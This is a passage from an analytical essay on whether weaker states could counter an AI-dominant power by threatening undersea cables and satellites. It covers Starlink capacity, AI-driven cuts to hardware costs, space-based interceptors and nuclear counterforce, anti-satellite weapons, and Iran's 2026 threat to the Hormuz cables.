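The laser links between satellites also limit how much traffic they can carry across an ocean. Each V3 satellite has six 400 Gbps links to other satellites, according to Converge Digest's *Starlink V3 Boosts Per-Satellite Downlink Capacity to 1 Tbps* (2026). Matching one 500 Tbps cable would take 1,250 of these links working in parallel. If each path across the Atlantic took five hops, the network would need 6,250 links and 12,500 lasers over the ocean at once. At the end of 2025, Starlink's whole constellation had just over 24,000 lasers, and they were older, slower models.

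### Priority traffic

A few hundred Gbps is still enough for the most important messages. If Taiwan had 300 Gbps and shared it equally among 23 million people, each would get 13 kilobits per second, enough for text or a poor-quality voice call. The same capacity could carry only 60,000 video streams. A government would have to reserve this capacity for the armed forces, hospitals, banks and other essential users.

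Taiwan already plans this way, though with far less capacity. It has more than 700 ground stations that use satellites owned by OneWeb and SES, mainly for government messages and low-quality video in an emergency. Starlink does not serve the island because SpaceX refused to form a joint venture with a local majority owner, which Taiwanese law requires of foreign operators. A government that relies on a private constellation as a backup therefore needs an agreement with the owner before a crisis.

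The dominant power would be better off than Taiwan, because a larger country has more satellites overhead. The United States covers about 2 per cent of the Earth's surface, so about 20 of 1,000 V3 satellites in orbit would be above it at any moment. Each satellite's radio links to ground stations have a total capacity of 1.2 Tbps. With enough ground stations ready, the 20 satellites could carry about 24 Tbps to and from the rest of the network, six times the generous estimate of 4 Tbps for all of Google's AI traffic. That capacity would not replace the cables, which also carry the world's films, backups and company databases.

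When the cable at Nome broke, a Starlink ground station kept essential services connected during the months the town waited for a repair. Such stations provide 10 Gbps each, so it would take 50,000 of them to match a single 500 Tbps cable.

Satellites might eventually carry some ordinary traffic too. SpaceX plans a constellation of about 100,000 V3 satellites, nine times as many as it has now, each with about 11 times the capacity of a current one. In theory that would raise the capacity over Taiwan from 300 Gbps to about 30 Tbps, more than a third of what Taiwan's cables can carry. The real gain would probably be smaller, because satellites serving the same area must share radio frequencies.

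### Replacing a damaged constellation

Larger rockets could greatly shorten recovery from an attack on satellites. At past launch rates, replacing 5,000 Starlink satellites would take between 19 months and three years. But SpaceX's Starship rocket can carry about 60 V3 satellites per launch, adding 60 Tbps of capacity. Eight full launches could add more capacity than the constellation would lose if an attack destroyed half of it.

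That capacity would be easier to destroy a second time. It would take 450 V3 satellites to provide the roughly 450 Tbps that 5,000 of the present satellites provide, so an attacker using one missile per satellite would need less than a tenth as many missiles. SpaceX would therefore lose some of the protection of large numbers if it used V3 satellites to provide the same service with fewer spacecraft.

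The laser links between Starlink's satellites make it less vulnerable to attacks on its ground stations. During a power cut across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the satellites sent customers' data to ground stations elsewhere in Europe. Starlink has over 100 ground station sites in the United States alone.

Satellites also wear out much sooner than cables. A Starlink satellite lasts about five years and an undersea cable 25 or more. If a war stopped launches, the constellation would shrink by roughly a fifth a year even if nobody attacked it.

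To keep 100,000 satellites in orbit, SpaceX would have to launch about 20,000 a year, enough to fill 333 Starships. TelecomTV's *SpaceX deploys V3 Starlink satellites as Starship reaches orbit* gives a planned rate of 10,000 satellites a year, which would sustain only about 50,000. Elon Musk has said Starship could fly 10,000 times a year by 2030, or about 27 times a day. *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* notes that SpaceX's Falcon 9 made a record 165 flights in 2025.

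Cost should not be a serious obstacle, because customers pay for much of the network. SpaceX's connectivity business took in $5.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* (Keith, 2026).

### Would AI make the hardware cheap?

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s (*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, AI Frontiers, 2026). The forecast assumes no progress in robotics, though such progress could cut costs further.

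The argument is that AI will learn to do most of the intellectual work in aerospace, as it has already done with much of software development, and that this work accounts for most of the cost. Pimpale supports the second claim with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, mostly on engineers, and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration, sales and legal work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials, technicians and more engineers.

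If AI made research and administration free, the direct costs would remain, and total spending would fall to between a half and a third of its present level. A tenfold saving would also require the direct costs to fall by 68 to 80 per cent.

Pimpale thinks an AI-dominant power could make the links redundant, because the price of a component includes its maker's research and testing. A star tracker, the instrument that determines which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Paperwork and the need for staff with security clearances also raise the price of military products, and AI could reduce both costs.

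AI would save the most on parts like the star tracker, which is expensive because its maker spreads the development cost over very few sales. It would probably save SpaceX less, because SpaceX already builds more than 70 satellites a week and spreads such costs over thousands of them. Among satellites, the biggest savings would be on those that governments buy a few at a time, such as the small navigation and missile-warning groups that are easiest to disable today. If a dominant power could buy 60 missile-warning satellites for the price of six, an attacker would need ten times as many successful hits to halve the group.

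Undersea cables would probably benefit less. Much of their cost is glass, metal and time at sea, and the dominant power could already afford more of them.

### Why cheaper does not mean sooner

AI could speed up the design of a cable or a ship, but design is only part of the work. Suppose a cable project takes four years, including one for design and planning. If AI did that year's work in a month, the project would still take more than three years. The builders would still have to make the cable, get permission from every country where it lands, wait for calm seas and lay it with one of a small number of ships.

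Space projects have a similar problem. Canales (2026) argues in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative* that a shortage of launches has replaced money and radio frequencies as the limit on every satellite constellation. SpaceX and its rivals are all waiting for Starship. A large stock of cheap satellites would be of little use in a crisis without rockets and launch sites to put them in orbit.

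New rockets also need testing, and some faults appear only in flight. Starship did not reach orbit until its 14th test flight, in September 2026. One engine shut down early, and SpaceX ended the flight after three hours instead of the planned ten. In July the company had released 20 V3 satellites to test their communications and then deliberately let them burn up. AI can analyse test results quickly, but producing them still requires flights.

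These limits would affect China differently if it led in AI. China builds about half of the world's new ships, so it could expand a repair fleet more easily than the United States could. But it is far behind the United States in satellite internet, where its planned rivals to Starlink are still small.

The limits would matter less if robots could build shipyards, satellites and rockets with little human help. An AI-dominant power might have such robots before anyone else. But it would first need to build factories to make them, and a weaker state might make its threats while the factories were still under construction.

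### Copying AI systems

An AI model is much easier to replace than a cable or a satellite. The hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters would take up 144 terabytes and fit on five of the largest hard drives. A company could keep copies in several data centres and in a vault, or send one abroad by plane if every cable were broken. After an attack, any surviving data centre with a copy and enough chips could start the model again.

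A working backup must include the model, the software that runs it, the records that customers depend on and the keys that unlock them. Staff must also practise restoring everything, because a backup can turn out to be incomplete. Each extra copy makes it easier to steal the model, so a dominant power would have to choose between resilience and secrecy. It could reduce that conflict by keeping all its copies at home, in data centres far apart and connected over land.

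Copying therefore weakens any threat to destroy an AI-dominant power's models, but it does not restore people or territory. If an army lost a battle because its satellites had failed, restarting every model within a day would not bring back the dead soldiers or the lost ground. An ally that surrendered while its cables were down might be lost for good. Chips and power stations destroyed in an attack also take years to replace.

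A weaker state would gain more by threatening lives, allies or the outcome of a war than by threatening the AI models. Backups can still reduce the harm to people if they cover ordinary services. A hospital with patient records and a suitable AI model on its own computers could keep treating patients after losing contact with a distant data centre.

### AI in the attacker's hands

AI could also make attacks easier. Porcellacchia and colleagues think that rapid progress in underwater drones is making a coordinated attack on a cable corridor more plausible. Pimpale writes that the difficulty of operating without human control still limits these drones, and expects AI research to help. Drones could patrol cables as well, but the defender would have to watch thousands of kilometres for an attacker who can choose where to strike.

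Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio to judge who would gain more from cheaper hardware. The ratio is how much one side must spend to counter each additional weapon the other side buys. Suppose a weaker state's drone costs $1 million and the dominant power must spend $5 million to stop it. If AI cuts only the dominant power's costs tenfold, stopping the drone costs $500,000, half the drone's price. If AI cuts both sides' costs tenfold, the weaker state keeps its five-to-one advantage.

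The outcome depends on how quickly useful AI spreads. A weaker state can improve a drone without the world's best model. It might use an older model, steal a newer one or buy equipment from another country. The dominant power's advantage should be greater in projects that need a lot of original research than in copying weapons that already work.

Pimpale notes that Anthropic's Mythos model is skilled at finding software flaws, and suggests that such a model could help an attacker confuse or delay missile-warning systems. The same skill might help someone break into the software that manages cables or satellites.

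An AI-dominant power ought to find many of these flaws first. It would still have to fix equipment in many countries, some of it old and privately owned, while an intruder may need only one unfixed flaw. Extra links are a poor defence if they all share that flaw. Ten cables on separate routes can all fail at once if their owners manage them with the same faulty software. To benefit from separate routes, a dominant power would also need some variety in equipment and a way to run the links by hand.

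### When dependence could outgrow the backups

Starlink's subscriber base doubled to 12 million in the year to June 2026, according to Mediasat's *Starlink подвоїв абонентську базу за рік і приніс SpaceX $4,3 млрд* (2026). The capacity SpaceX had launched rose by only about 60 per cent over roughly the same period, from the 450 Tbps that Starlink reported in mid-2025 to an estimated 730 Tbps. The subscriber count is a crude measure of dependence, because many subscribers have another way to get online. But SpaceX's revenue from businesses and governments also grew by 91 per cent in the year to September, and some of these customers use the network for essential work.

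The main improvements to the links will arrive at different times:

| Improvement | Expected date |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 V3 satellites in orbit | second quarter of 2027 |
| Global Marine's new repair ship | late 2029 |
| Synapse cable | 2029 or 2030 |
| Waterworth cable | around 2030 |
| Military hardware ten times cheaper, on Pimpale's forecast | mid-2030s |

Dependence on cables is most likely to grow faster than the backups between now and about 2030. American companies are adding computing power and foreign customers every month, while the large new routes are still years away. Repair capacity could lag into the mid-2030s, because owners must replace most of the ageing ships just to keep the fleet at its present size.

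Satellite communications could catch up sooner. If Starship flies often, the first 1,000 V3 satellites would more than double Starlink's current capacity. However, Musk's target dates have often slipped. Only 52 of these satellites had been launched by mid-November, so reaching 1,000 by mid-2027 would take at least 16 more full flights.

SpaceX could also create a new dependence on low orbit. It plans up to a million satellites, called Starmind, that would work as AI data centres there. If companies moved a large share of their AI computing to these satellites, an attack on low orbit could destroy the machines that run the models as well as the links to them.

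## Could attacks on satellites preserve a weaker state's nuclear deterrent?

Protecting its nuclear deterrent may give a weaker state a more urgent reason to attack satellites than hurting its rival's economy or army. Satellites could help an AI-dominant power find the weaker state's nuclear missiles before launch or shoot them down afterwards. If the weaker state disabled those satellites, enough missiles might get through to keep its threat of retaliation believable. This could work if the state disabled them during a crisis, before its rival attacked. It would do little against a surprise attack, and it could itself start a nuclear war.

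### How a disarming strike might work

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could make it practical for a state to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s, with either the United States or China as the attacker. AI would make military hardware so much cheaper and quicker to design that the attacker could build the necessary systems in two to five years, before its rival adapted.

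The strike would come in peacetime, when most nuclear weapons are in known places. Silos cannot move, bombers are at their airfields, and Russia and China keep their mobile launchers (large trucks that carry one missile each) in garrisons. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, but Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

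More accurate warheads could make such a strike easier for a government to consider, because they could be much smaller and kill fewer people. A 1986 study estimated that an attack on American missile silos with 500-kiloton warheads would kill between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people through fallout alone. A warhead that landed within 10 to 15 metres of a silo could destroy it with a yield of about 0.3 kilotons. Pimpale estimates that a strike with such small warheads would kill tens of thousands.

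Some weapons would probably survive, most likely on a submarine at sea. The United States has only 44 interceptors designed to protect the whole country from long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would give a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, if the misses were independent, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads, and a single submarine can launch dozens.

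### A hundred thousand interceptors

Pimpale's solution includes about 100,000 space-based interceptors, weapons in orbit built to destroy missiles in flight. They would hit a missile in its first few minutes, while its engines were still burning and before it released its warheads and decoys. The United States worked on this idea in the late 1980s under the name Brilliant Pebbles and has revived it in Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project.

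The number is so large because each interceptor circles the Earth and is rarely near the site of a launch. Pimpale supposes that it takes 10,000 interceptors to keep one within reach of any given site. Stopping ten missiles fired together from one place would then take 100,000. Some submarines carry 20 missiles and can fire about one a minute, so the attacker would also want many more interceptors on the ground.

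Pimpale estimates the cost as follows:

- launch: 100,000 interceptors × 1,000 kg × $100 per kg = $10 billion
- manufacture: 100,000 interceptors × $100,000 = $10 billion

Both figures are guesses about future prices. Launching a kilogram now costs about $1,600, and Pimpale calculates from a 1988 estimate that a Brilliant Pebbles interceptor would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million in today's money. At those prices, the constellation would cost about $250 billion to $310 billion.

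Winter-Levy gave a far higher figure in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said the United States was discussing a missile defence that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. That figure probably covers much more than building and launching interceptors, but the difference shows how much Pimpale's argument depends on AI cutting costs.

### Which steps need satellites?

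Some parts of the strike depend on satellites much more than others:

| Step | Could it work without satellites? |
|---|---|
| Hitting silos, airfields and garrisons | Yes, because the attacker already knows where they are |
| Finding submarines at sea | Partly, with sonar and underwater drones |
| Tracking launchers that have left their garrisons | Barely, because aircraft and hidden ground sensors are poor substitutes |
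| Intercepting missiles just after launch | No, because the interceptors are in orbit |
| Intercepting warheads later in flight | Partly, with radars and missiles on the ground |

A weaker state therefore could not save its silos by attacking satellites at the last minute, but it might save launchers that had already left their garrisons and help surviving missiles get past the interceptors.

Pimpale mentions attacks on satellites only in passing. A retaliating state could attack the satellites that guide interceptors, perhaps by dazzling them with lasers, though their designers allow for losing a few. A rival that saw the constellation being built could also develop anti-satellite weapons before it was finished. But the essay's main list of counters includes only a nuclear build-up, doomsday weapons, treaties and attacks on AI development.

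One reason may be that Pimpale expects the attacker's satellites to be fairly safe after a first strike, because the defender's surviving forces would be few and poorly coordinated, and many would have no anti-satellite weapons. This is a good argument against waiting until after a first strike to attack satellites, but it does not apply to a state that attacks them during a crisis, while its forces are intact.

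Even then, clearing a path through the interceptors would be difficult. On Pimpale's assumptions, only about ten of the 100,000 would be within reach of a launch site at any moment. If the weaker state destroyed those ten, others would move into range within minutes, so it would have to attack them just as it launched its missiles. It could instead use up the ten interceptors by firing ten more missiles. Anti-satellite weapons would therefore be most valuable to a state with too few missiles to overwhelm the defence, such as North Korea, but such a state is also less likely to have them.

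A nuclear explosion in orbit would affect far more interceptors, but perhaps too slowly. In the simulation by Petersen and colleagues, most satellites were still working a day after the explosion, so a state might have to detonate its weapon days before launching its missiles. Hardened interceptors could last even longer.

Radar satellites might detect a submarine's wake, and lasers can find a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface if there are no clouds. Satellites matter more when China is searching for American submarines than when the United States is searching for Chinese or Russian ones. American submarines patrol the open ocean, so China would have to search enormous areas. Chinese and Russian submarines tend to stay in protected waters near home, where the United States could concentrate its sonar and drones. Anti-satellite weapons might therefore do more to protect American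 submarines from an AI-dominant China than to protect Chinese or Russian submarines from an AI-dominant United States.

### Keeping launchers hidden

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state in a crisis could destroy or impair satellites to create gaps in their coverage, then move its mobile launchers during those gaps. She called this provocative and less likely in peacetime.

Even a short gap in satellite coverage could help. A launcher driving at 60 km an hour that disappears from view for half an hour could be anywhere within 30 km of where it was last seen, an area of up to 2,800 square kilometres. After an hour, the area would be four times as large. The attacker would have to search it again or bombard it with some of its limited supply of nuclear warheads. AI could shrink the area by working out where the launcher was likely to go.

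Radar satellites pass over a given place about once every 30 minutes, according to Pimpale, so launchers can move between passes. The United States and China are working towards continuous coverage, which would close these gaps. Anti-satellite weapons could reopen them, but a weaker state could also hide its launchers without attacking satellites. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and opaque cloth on top blocks cameras. Pimpale thinks a state could build such tunnels within months. The stronger state might respond with satellites that detect exhaust fumes leaking through the mesh, which would force the weaker state to build sealed tunnels at much greater expense.

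Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will let anyone disarm a major nuclear power, because the attacker would have to find nearly every weapon at once and could never rehearse the attack. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. On this view, anti-satellite weapons only have to leave the attacker's leaders unsure that they have found every weapon, which doesn't require blinding the attacker completely.

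How much doubt is enough to deter an attack depends on what losses the attacker would accept. Winter-Levy described a long-running dispute about this. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal would be almost pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. But American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who thinks this way might strike despite some gaps in satellite coverage, especially if interceptors could shoot down a few surviving missiles.

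### Buying time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a less optimistic view of deterrence in the long run. It argues that nuclear weapons mostly give a state time, which is useful only if it can develop or deploy advanced AI of its own. China could probably use the time to keep its deterrent working. Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and armed forces would gradually become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overpower.

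The essay's reasoning also applies to anti-satellite weapons, though it does not discuss them. An attack on satellites would delay a disarming strike until the leading state launched replacements. With better AI and more rockets, that state could replace its satellites faster than its rival could build new weapons. China might use the delay to catch up, but Russia would probably face the same threat again a few years later.

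The essay also gives reasons to doubt that Pimpale's interceptors would work. It says the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many more for a modern missile that finishes its launch phase faster. A rival could overwhelm the system with a large salvo from a few places. The rival would also have at least three years to respond, because the Trump administration expects Golden Dome to take that long.

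A dominant power might never attempt a disarming strike. The essay suggests it could instead demand a series of small concessions, each too minor to justify nuclear war. Attacking satellites to protect missiles would not help much against such demands.

### Soviet and Russian planning

The idea of protecting a nuclear deterrent by destroying satellites is old. Stein argues that Moscow has long planned to destroy American satellites as part of the first blow in a nuclear war, to keep Russia's own nuclear threat credible.

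The Soviet Union began work in 1961 on a satellite that would manoeuvre close to its target and explode, and had it in service from 1978 to 1993. The United States had few warning satellites at the time, so the Soviets could threaten them without nuclear weapons.

In the 1980s President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which included Brilliant Pebbles, alarmed Soviet planners, who assumed it would work. They put more effort into anti-satellite missiles, lasers and orbital mines, with mixed results. In May 1987 a test platform for a laser weapon rotated 360 degrees instead of 180, fired its engines in the wrong direction and burned up over the Pacific.

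Stein thinks Golden Dome is provoking a similar response, but this time there would be too many targets for ordinary weapons. Russia might instead "take LEO off the board" by using a nuclear weapon to disable low-orbit satellites of every kind, including interceptors. Russia is also working on ways to evade missile defences. Its Sarmat missile, tested in May 2026, can approach the United States over Antarctica, away from radars that face north. But that route would not protect it from interceptors in orbit, which could hit a missile soon after launch, whichever way it was heading.

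Stein's evidence is stronger for the Soviet programmes, which left a detailed record, than for current Russian thinking. The evidence for the latter comes largely from articles in *Military Thought*, a journal affiliated with the Russian defence ministry. These articles show what Russian military writers are debating, which may differ from Russia's war plans.

Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *RUSI says Russia may use nuclear arms against US satellites*, Kaushal thinks Russia is unlikely to have enough anti-satellite missiles to attack a large defence constellation soon, and that its Peresvet lasers can only dazzle satellites temporarily. He sees a strong case for Russia to field nuclear weapons in space eventually. He cites an estimate that a 110-kiloton explosion could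 affect about 20 per cent of satellites, some only for a while. Even brief disruption might be enough if Russia's missiles were already in flight.

That weapon may be closer than Kaushal's "eventually" suggests. FPRI's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes a report by three German news organisations that Western intelligence services agree Russia may put a nuclear-armed satellite into orbit by the end of the year. In the podcast *Moscow Storage Wars* (2026), arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein discussed the leaked German intelligence behind such reports and the difficulties it raised, including how to translate the German terms for likelihood. The reports are a serious warning, but they do not prove that Russia has decided to launch.

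### How an attack on satellites could start a nuclear war

Satellites that detect missile launches can both warn of a nuclear attack and guide interceptors. A weaker state might blind them only to make sure its own retaliation got through. But a state preparing a nuclear first strike would also have good reason to blind them, and the victim could not tell which motive was behind the attack.

Losing its early-warning satellites would also cut the time an American president has to assess an attack and decide how to respond by about half. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Satellites can detect it almost immediately, whereas ground radars give only about 15 minutes' warning, according to Pimpale.

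Attacks on other satellites could cause similar alarm. All GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions. A White House official said in 1997 that American policy was to confirm a nuclear detonation before retaliating. A weaker state that destroyed GPS satellites to make conventional bombs miss would also damage the system that provides this confirmation. Some military communications satellites also carry nuclear launch orders, so an attack on them could look like an attempt to prevent retaliation.

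In 1967 a solar flare temporarily disabled American early-warning radars, and officials at first suspected Soviet jamming. In a future crisis, officials might similarly suspect an attack if a solar storm or a piece of debris disabled a satellite, especially if someone had already attacked other satellites.

The weaker state could also make this mistake. Russia has six of its ten planned warning satellites, so losing one would matter. According to Payload's *How to Better Deter Russia in Orbit*, an Atlantic Council report found that Russia's worries about its own vulnerability make it more likely to misread American actions in orbit as an attempt to disarm it.

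A state that fears a surprise strike also has a reason to attack satellites early. A missile needs hours to reach a warning satellite in geostationary orbit, but a nuclear strike from a nearby submarine could arrive in under ten minutes. The weaker state would therefore have to fire before it knew whether a strike was coming. If it waited, it might lose its anti-satellite weapons along with its nuclear ones. The dominant power would know this, and might strike first to protect its satellites. Kaushal forecasts that Russia will rely less on hiding its missiles and more on being ready to strike early, which is consistent with this pressure to act early.

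AI could make the weaker state more nervous because some of the leader's progress would be invisible. Everyone would notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit. But Winter-Levy pointed out that a state could use AI to learn much more from intelligence it already collects, and its rivals might never know. A weaker state that could not tell whether its launchers were still hidden might assume they had been found.

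Governments disagree about whether anti-satellite weapons make nuclear war more or less likely. The Arms Control Association reports that the American general James Dickinson said Russia's weapons undermine stability, while Russian military leaders say they restore it. Both could be right, because such weapons may reassure Russia in peacetime that it can still retaliate, yet make a crisis more dangerous. Baklitskiy (2023), in *Strategic Stability in Outer Space After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, considered the taboo against physically attacking satellites the most essential part of stability in space, and judged that it had survived the invasion.

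The dominant power could reduce the danger by spreading its warning sensors over many satellites, so that losing a few would not blind it or cause panic. Klein and Starling-Daniels (2026), in *Countering Russian escalation in space*, rank this kind of resilience above threats of punishment as a way to deter Russia. But if Stein is right, larger constellations also encourage Russia to develop nuclear weapons that can disable them all. Mesh tunnels and decoys are a safer option for a weaker state because they can hide launchers without interfering with anyone's warning of a nuclear attack.

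## Would the threat be believed, and what could it win?

Tony O'Sullivan, chief executive of the network operator RETN, has compared the ability to cut deep-sea cables to a nuclear weapon. His full remark, quoted in Chik's *Deep-sea cable cutting can be a weapon of deterrence like nukes*, is narrower than that headline. He accepted that a single use would do far less damage than a nuclear weapon, but said the two are alike in that the threat matters more than the use. He said the purpose was to make a population uneasy and so disrupt the normal work of its government, which is a more modest aim than making a powerful state call off an invasion.

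O'Sullivan also told Chik that naive network design was the greater danger to the internet. In a June 2026 interview with Capacity, he advised operators to build networks that cope with disruption instead of trying to prevent it. RETN sells network routes, so he has an interest in that advice, but it weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons, because nobody can design a city to cope with a nuclear strike.

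Cable faults are routine, whereas no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Alarming governments does not always win concessions. NATO responded to suspected sabotage in the Baltic by launching a patrol mission, Baltic Sentry, in January 2025.

### Hiding an attack or owning it

An attack wins no concessions if the victim thinks it was an accident, but an attacker that admits responsibility tells the victim whom to punish. The attacker could admit it in private and deny it in public. The victim's leaders might even prefer that, since they could give way without public humiliation or pressure to retaliate. But the message could leak, or the victim could publish it to rally its allies. The claim could also be a bluff, since so many cables break every year that a state can always find one to take credit for.

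Russia generally prefers denial. A specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief said that Western forces catch Russian undersea operations all the time and that Russia then denies responsibility. Denial lets Russia harass other countries with few consequences, but it gives the victim no clear terms to accept. The technology that Russian crews rehearsed near Svalbard is designed to leave no trace, so it would be more useful for surprise in a war than for bargaining.

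### How much is a threat worth?

A government that cares only about costs should give way to a threat if

chance of an attack × damage from the attack > cost of giving way

Suppose an attack on many cables would cost a dominant power with a $30 trillion economy 1 per cent of its annual output, or $300 billion, if the damage lasted a year. Suppose also that the target sees a 50 per cent chance of an attack if it refuses the demand. The table starts with these assumptions and adds one complication in each row; all the numbers are illustrative.

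| Assumption added | Damage, as share of annual output | Chance of attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rerouting, and no repairs for a year | 1% | 50% | $150 billion |
| Rerouting prevents three-quarters of the harm | 0.25% | 50% | $37.5 billion |
| Crews finish repairs in three months | 0.0625% | 50% | $9.4 billion |
| The weaker state's own losses make it hesitate | 0.0625% | 10% | $1.9 billion |

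At first the target should be willing to give up anything worth less than $150 billion, but by the last row it should refuse any demand that would cost more than about $2 billion. That limit would rise to $7.5 billion if the weaker state could keep repair ships away for the whole year.

The chance of an attack is lower in the last row because carrying out the threat after the target has refused would do the weaker state more harm than good. Cutting the cables would damage its own economy and invite retaliation without winning the concession. The main benefit would be a reputation for carrying out its threats.

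The formula also assumes that the danger ends when the target concedes. If the target still expected a 5 per cent chance of attack afterwards, conceding would remove only half of the 10 per cent risk and be worth half as much. A weaker state therefore needs to make its promise not to attack after a concession as believable as its threat.

Cable cuts might also lead to war. If refusing the demand carried a 1 per cent chance of a war that cost 20 per cent of a year's output, the expected loss from war alone would be $60 billion, over 30 times the figure in the last row. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It is the strongest support for O'Sullivan's comparison, because most of the threat's force would come from what might follow the cuts. But the weaker state would face the same risk of war and would probably suffer more.

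### Iran's open threat

Iran made such a threat in October 2026. The United States and Israel had gone to war with it in February, a June agreement to stop the fighting had broken down, and the US Navy was blockading Iran. Hossein Mohebi, spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), said that the world's data depended on seven cables under the Strait of Hormuz and that he was pointing this out "so that the enemy knows", according to International Business Times UK's *Iran Threatens 'World's Internet'*.

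Another IRGC official, Yadollah Javani, said Iran could target the cables if anyone attacked its infrastructure. The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) reports that two anonymous security officials then told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans and would try to prevent repairs. The threat could therefore be attributed to Iran, had a stated condition, and addressed the problem of quick repair. Iran had also shown it was willing to attack digital infrastructure. In March its strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged infrastructure near another in Bahrain.

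The threat was weakest in the harm it could do to the United States. Alan Mauldin of TeleGeography told Reuters that less than 1 per cent of international bandwidth passes through the strait. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran may cause digital catastrophe in Middle East* gives a figure of more than 15 per cent, which it attributes to the Stimson Center. TeleGeography tracks cable capacity as its business, and the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, agrees that some media reports have exaggerated the strait's importance.

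Most of the damage would fall on Iran's neighbours. Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Iraq have few alternative routes. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are less exposed, because most of the UAE's cables land outside the strait and Saudi Arabia gets most of its bandwidth from the Red Sea. The Red Sea would be a more significant target. Mauldin estimates that it carries about 10 per cent of traffic between world regions, and Iran's Houthi allies are nearby. Iran has not publicly threatened the cables there.

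Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks Iran wants Gulf governments and company executives to lobby President Trump on its behalf. *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, extended the threat to the region's data centres and claimed that attacks on them could cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression. About six analysts consulted by CNN disagreed, saying that large and sustained attacks would seriously hurt the Gulf but not the American economy, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*. After the March strikes, Amazon moved computing work to other regions.

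The threat did not protect Iran from every attack. In November the United States struck Qeshm, an Iranian island in the strait. Iran said it had hit American military sites in Kuwait in return, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk.

A larger bombing campaign had not resumed by early December, but American officials gave reasons unrelated to cables. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reports that Trump had promised not to strike before the November elections, and that American and Israeli planning for new strikes continued. Mediafax's *Iranul ordonă înăsprirea blocadei din Strâmtoarea Ormuz* (2026) reports that Trump said in late November that attacks could resume after New Year. On 2 December Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he saw no reason for military action while Iran's economy was deteriorating.

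These statements do not settle the matter, because leaders rarely admit that a threat has deterred them. Iran could also do far more harm by stopping oil tankers in the strait than by cutting the cables under it, so any caution in Washington is poor evidence that the cable threat worked.

An unnamed Iranian spokesman said the government had considered cutting the cables several times during the war but held back because it would mean "declaring war on the whole world", according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack undersea cables in the Strait of Hormuz*. Mohammad Jalili, an Iranian political analyst, also wrote in a commentary for the Mehr news agency that damage to shared cables might push neutral countries towards the United States. He added that getting a weapon past the defences, doing damage and changing the enemy's policy are separate achievements.

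### What the weaker state would lose

China has more to lose than anyone else likely to make such a threat. It is the world's largest exporter, and its companies need data links to take orders, arrange shipping and receive payment. In Porcellacchia and colleagues' simulation of a cable war in the South China Sea, losses were large across China's neighbourhood. China would also endanger its own satellites if it made a whole orbit unusable.

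A war over Taiwan could make the threat easier to believe. If fighting or sanctions had already stopped much of China's trade, China would lose little more by cutting cables. But by then the threat would come too late to prevent the war.

Russia is less exposed because it has land connections and trades much less with the West than it did before 2022. It would worry more about retaliation against other assets. Much of its oil leaves through the Baltic, where NATO navies could stop the tankers, and losing that income would probably hurt it more than losing data traffic.

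Iran can tolerate poor connections better than most countries. Tasnim, a news agency linked to the IRGC, said that Iran would suffer less than its neighbours if the Hormuz cables failed. The government had already imposed a nearly three-month internet blackout on its own people, according to Feedbagel's *Iran threatens to disrupt subsea internet cables under Strait of Hormuz*. But Iraq, an important trading partner for Iran, would be among the worst-hit countries because its only two international undersea cable systems pass through Iranian waters.

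North Korea would lose the least, because it reaches the internet over land, through China and Russia, and most of its people have no access. Its main risk would be angering China.

Having little to lose makes a threat more believable, but Iran and North Korea would struggle to reach the cables that matter most to the United States. China and Russia have better means of attacking those cables but also more to lose from a wider conflict.

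### American ownership as counter-leverage

About 70 per cent of global data flows cross at least one American-owned cable, so the United States could respond to a threat by denying the other side access to those cables. Porcellacchia and colleagues simulated such an embargo by cutting off one country at a time from every cable with an American owner, while all other countries kept their access. The simulated losses were substantial, and were largest in Central and South America, where alternatives are scarcest.

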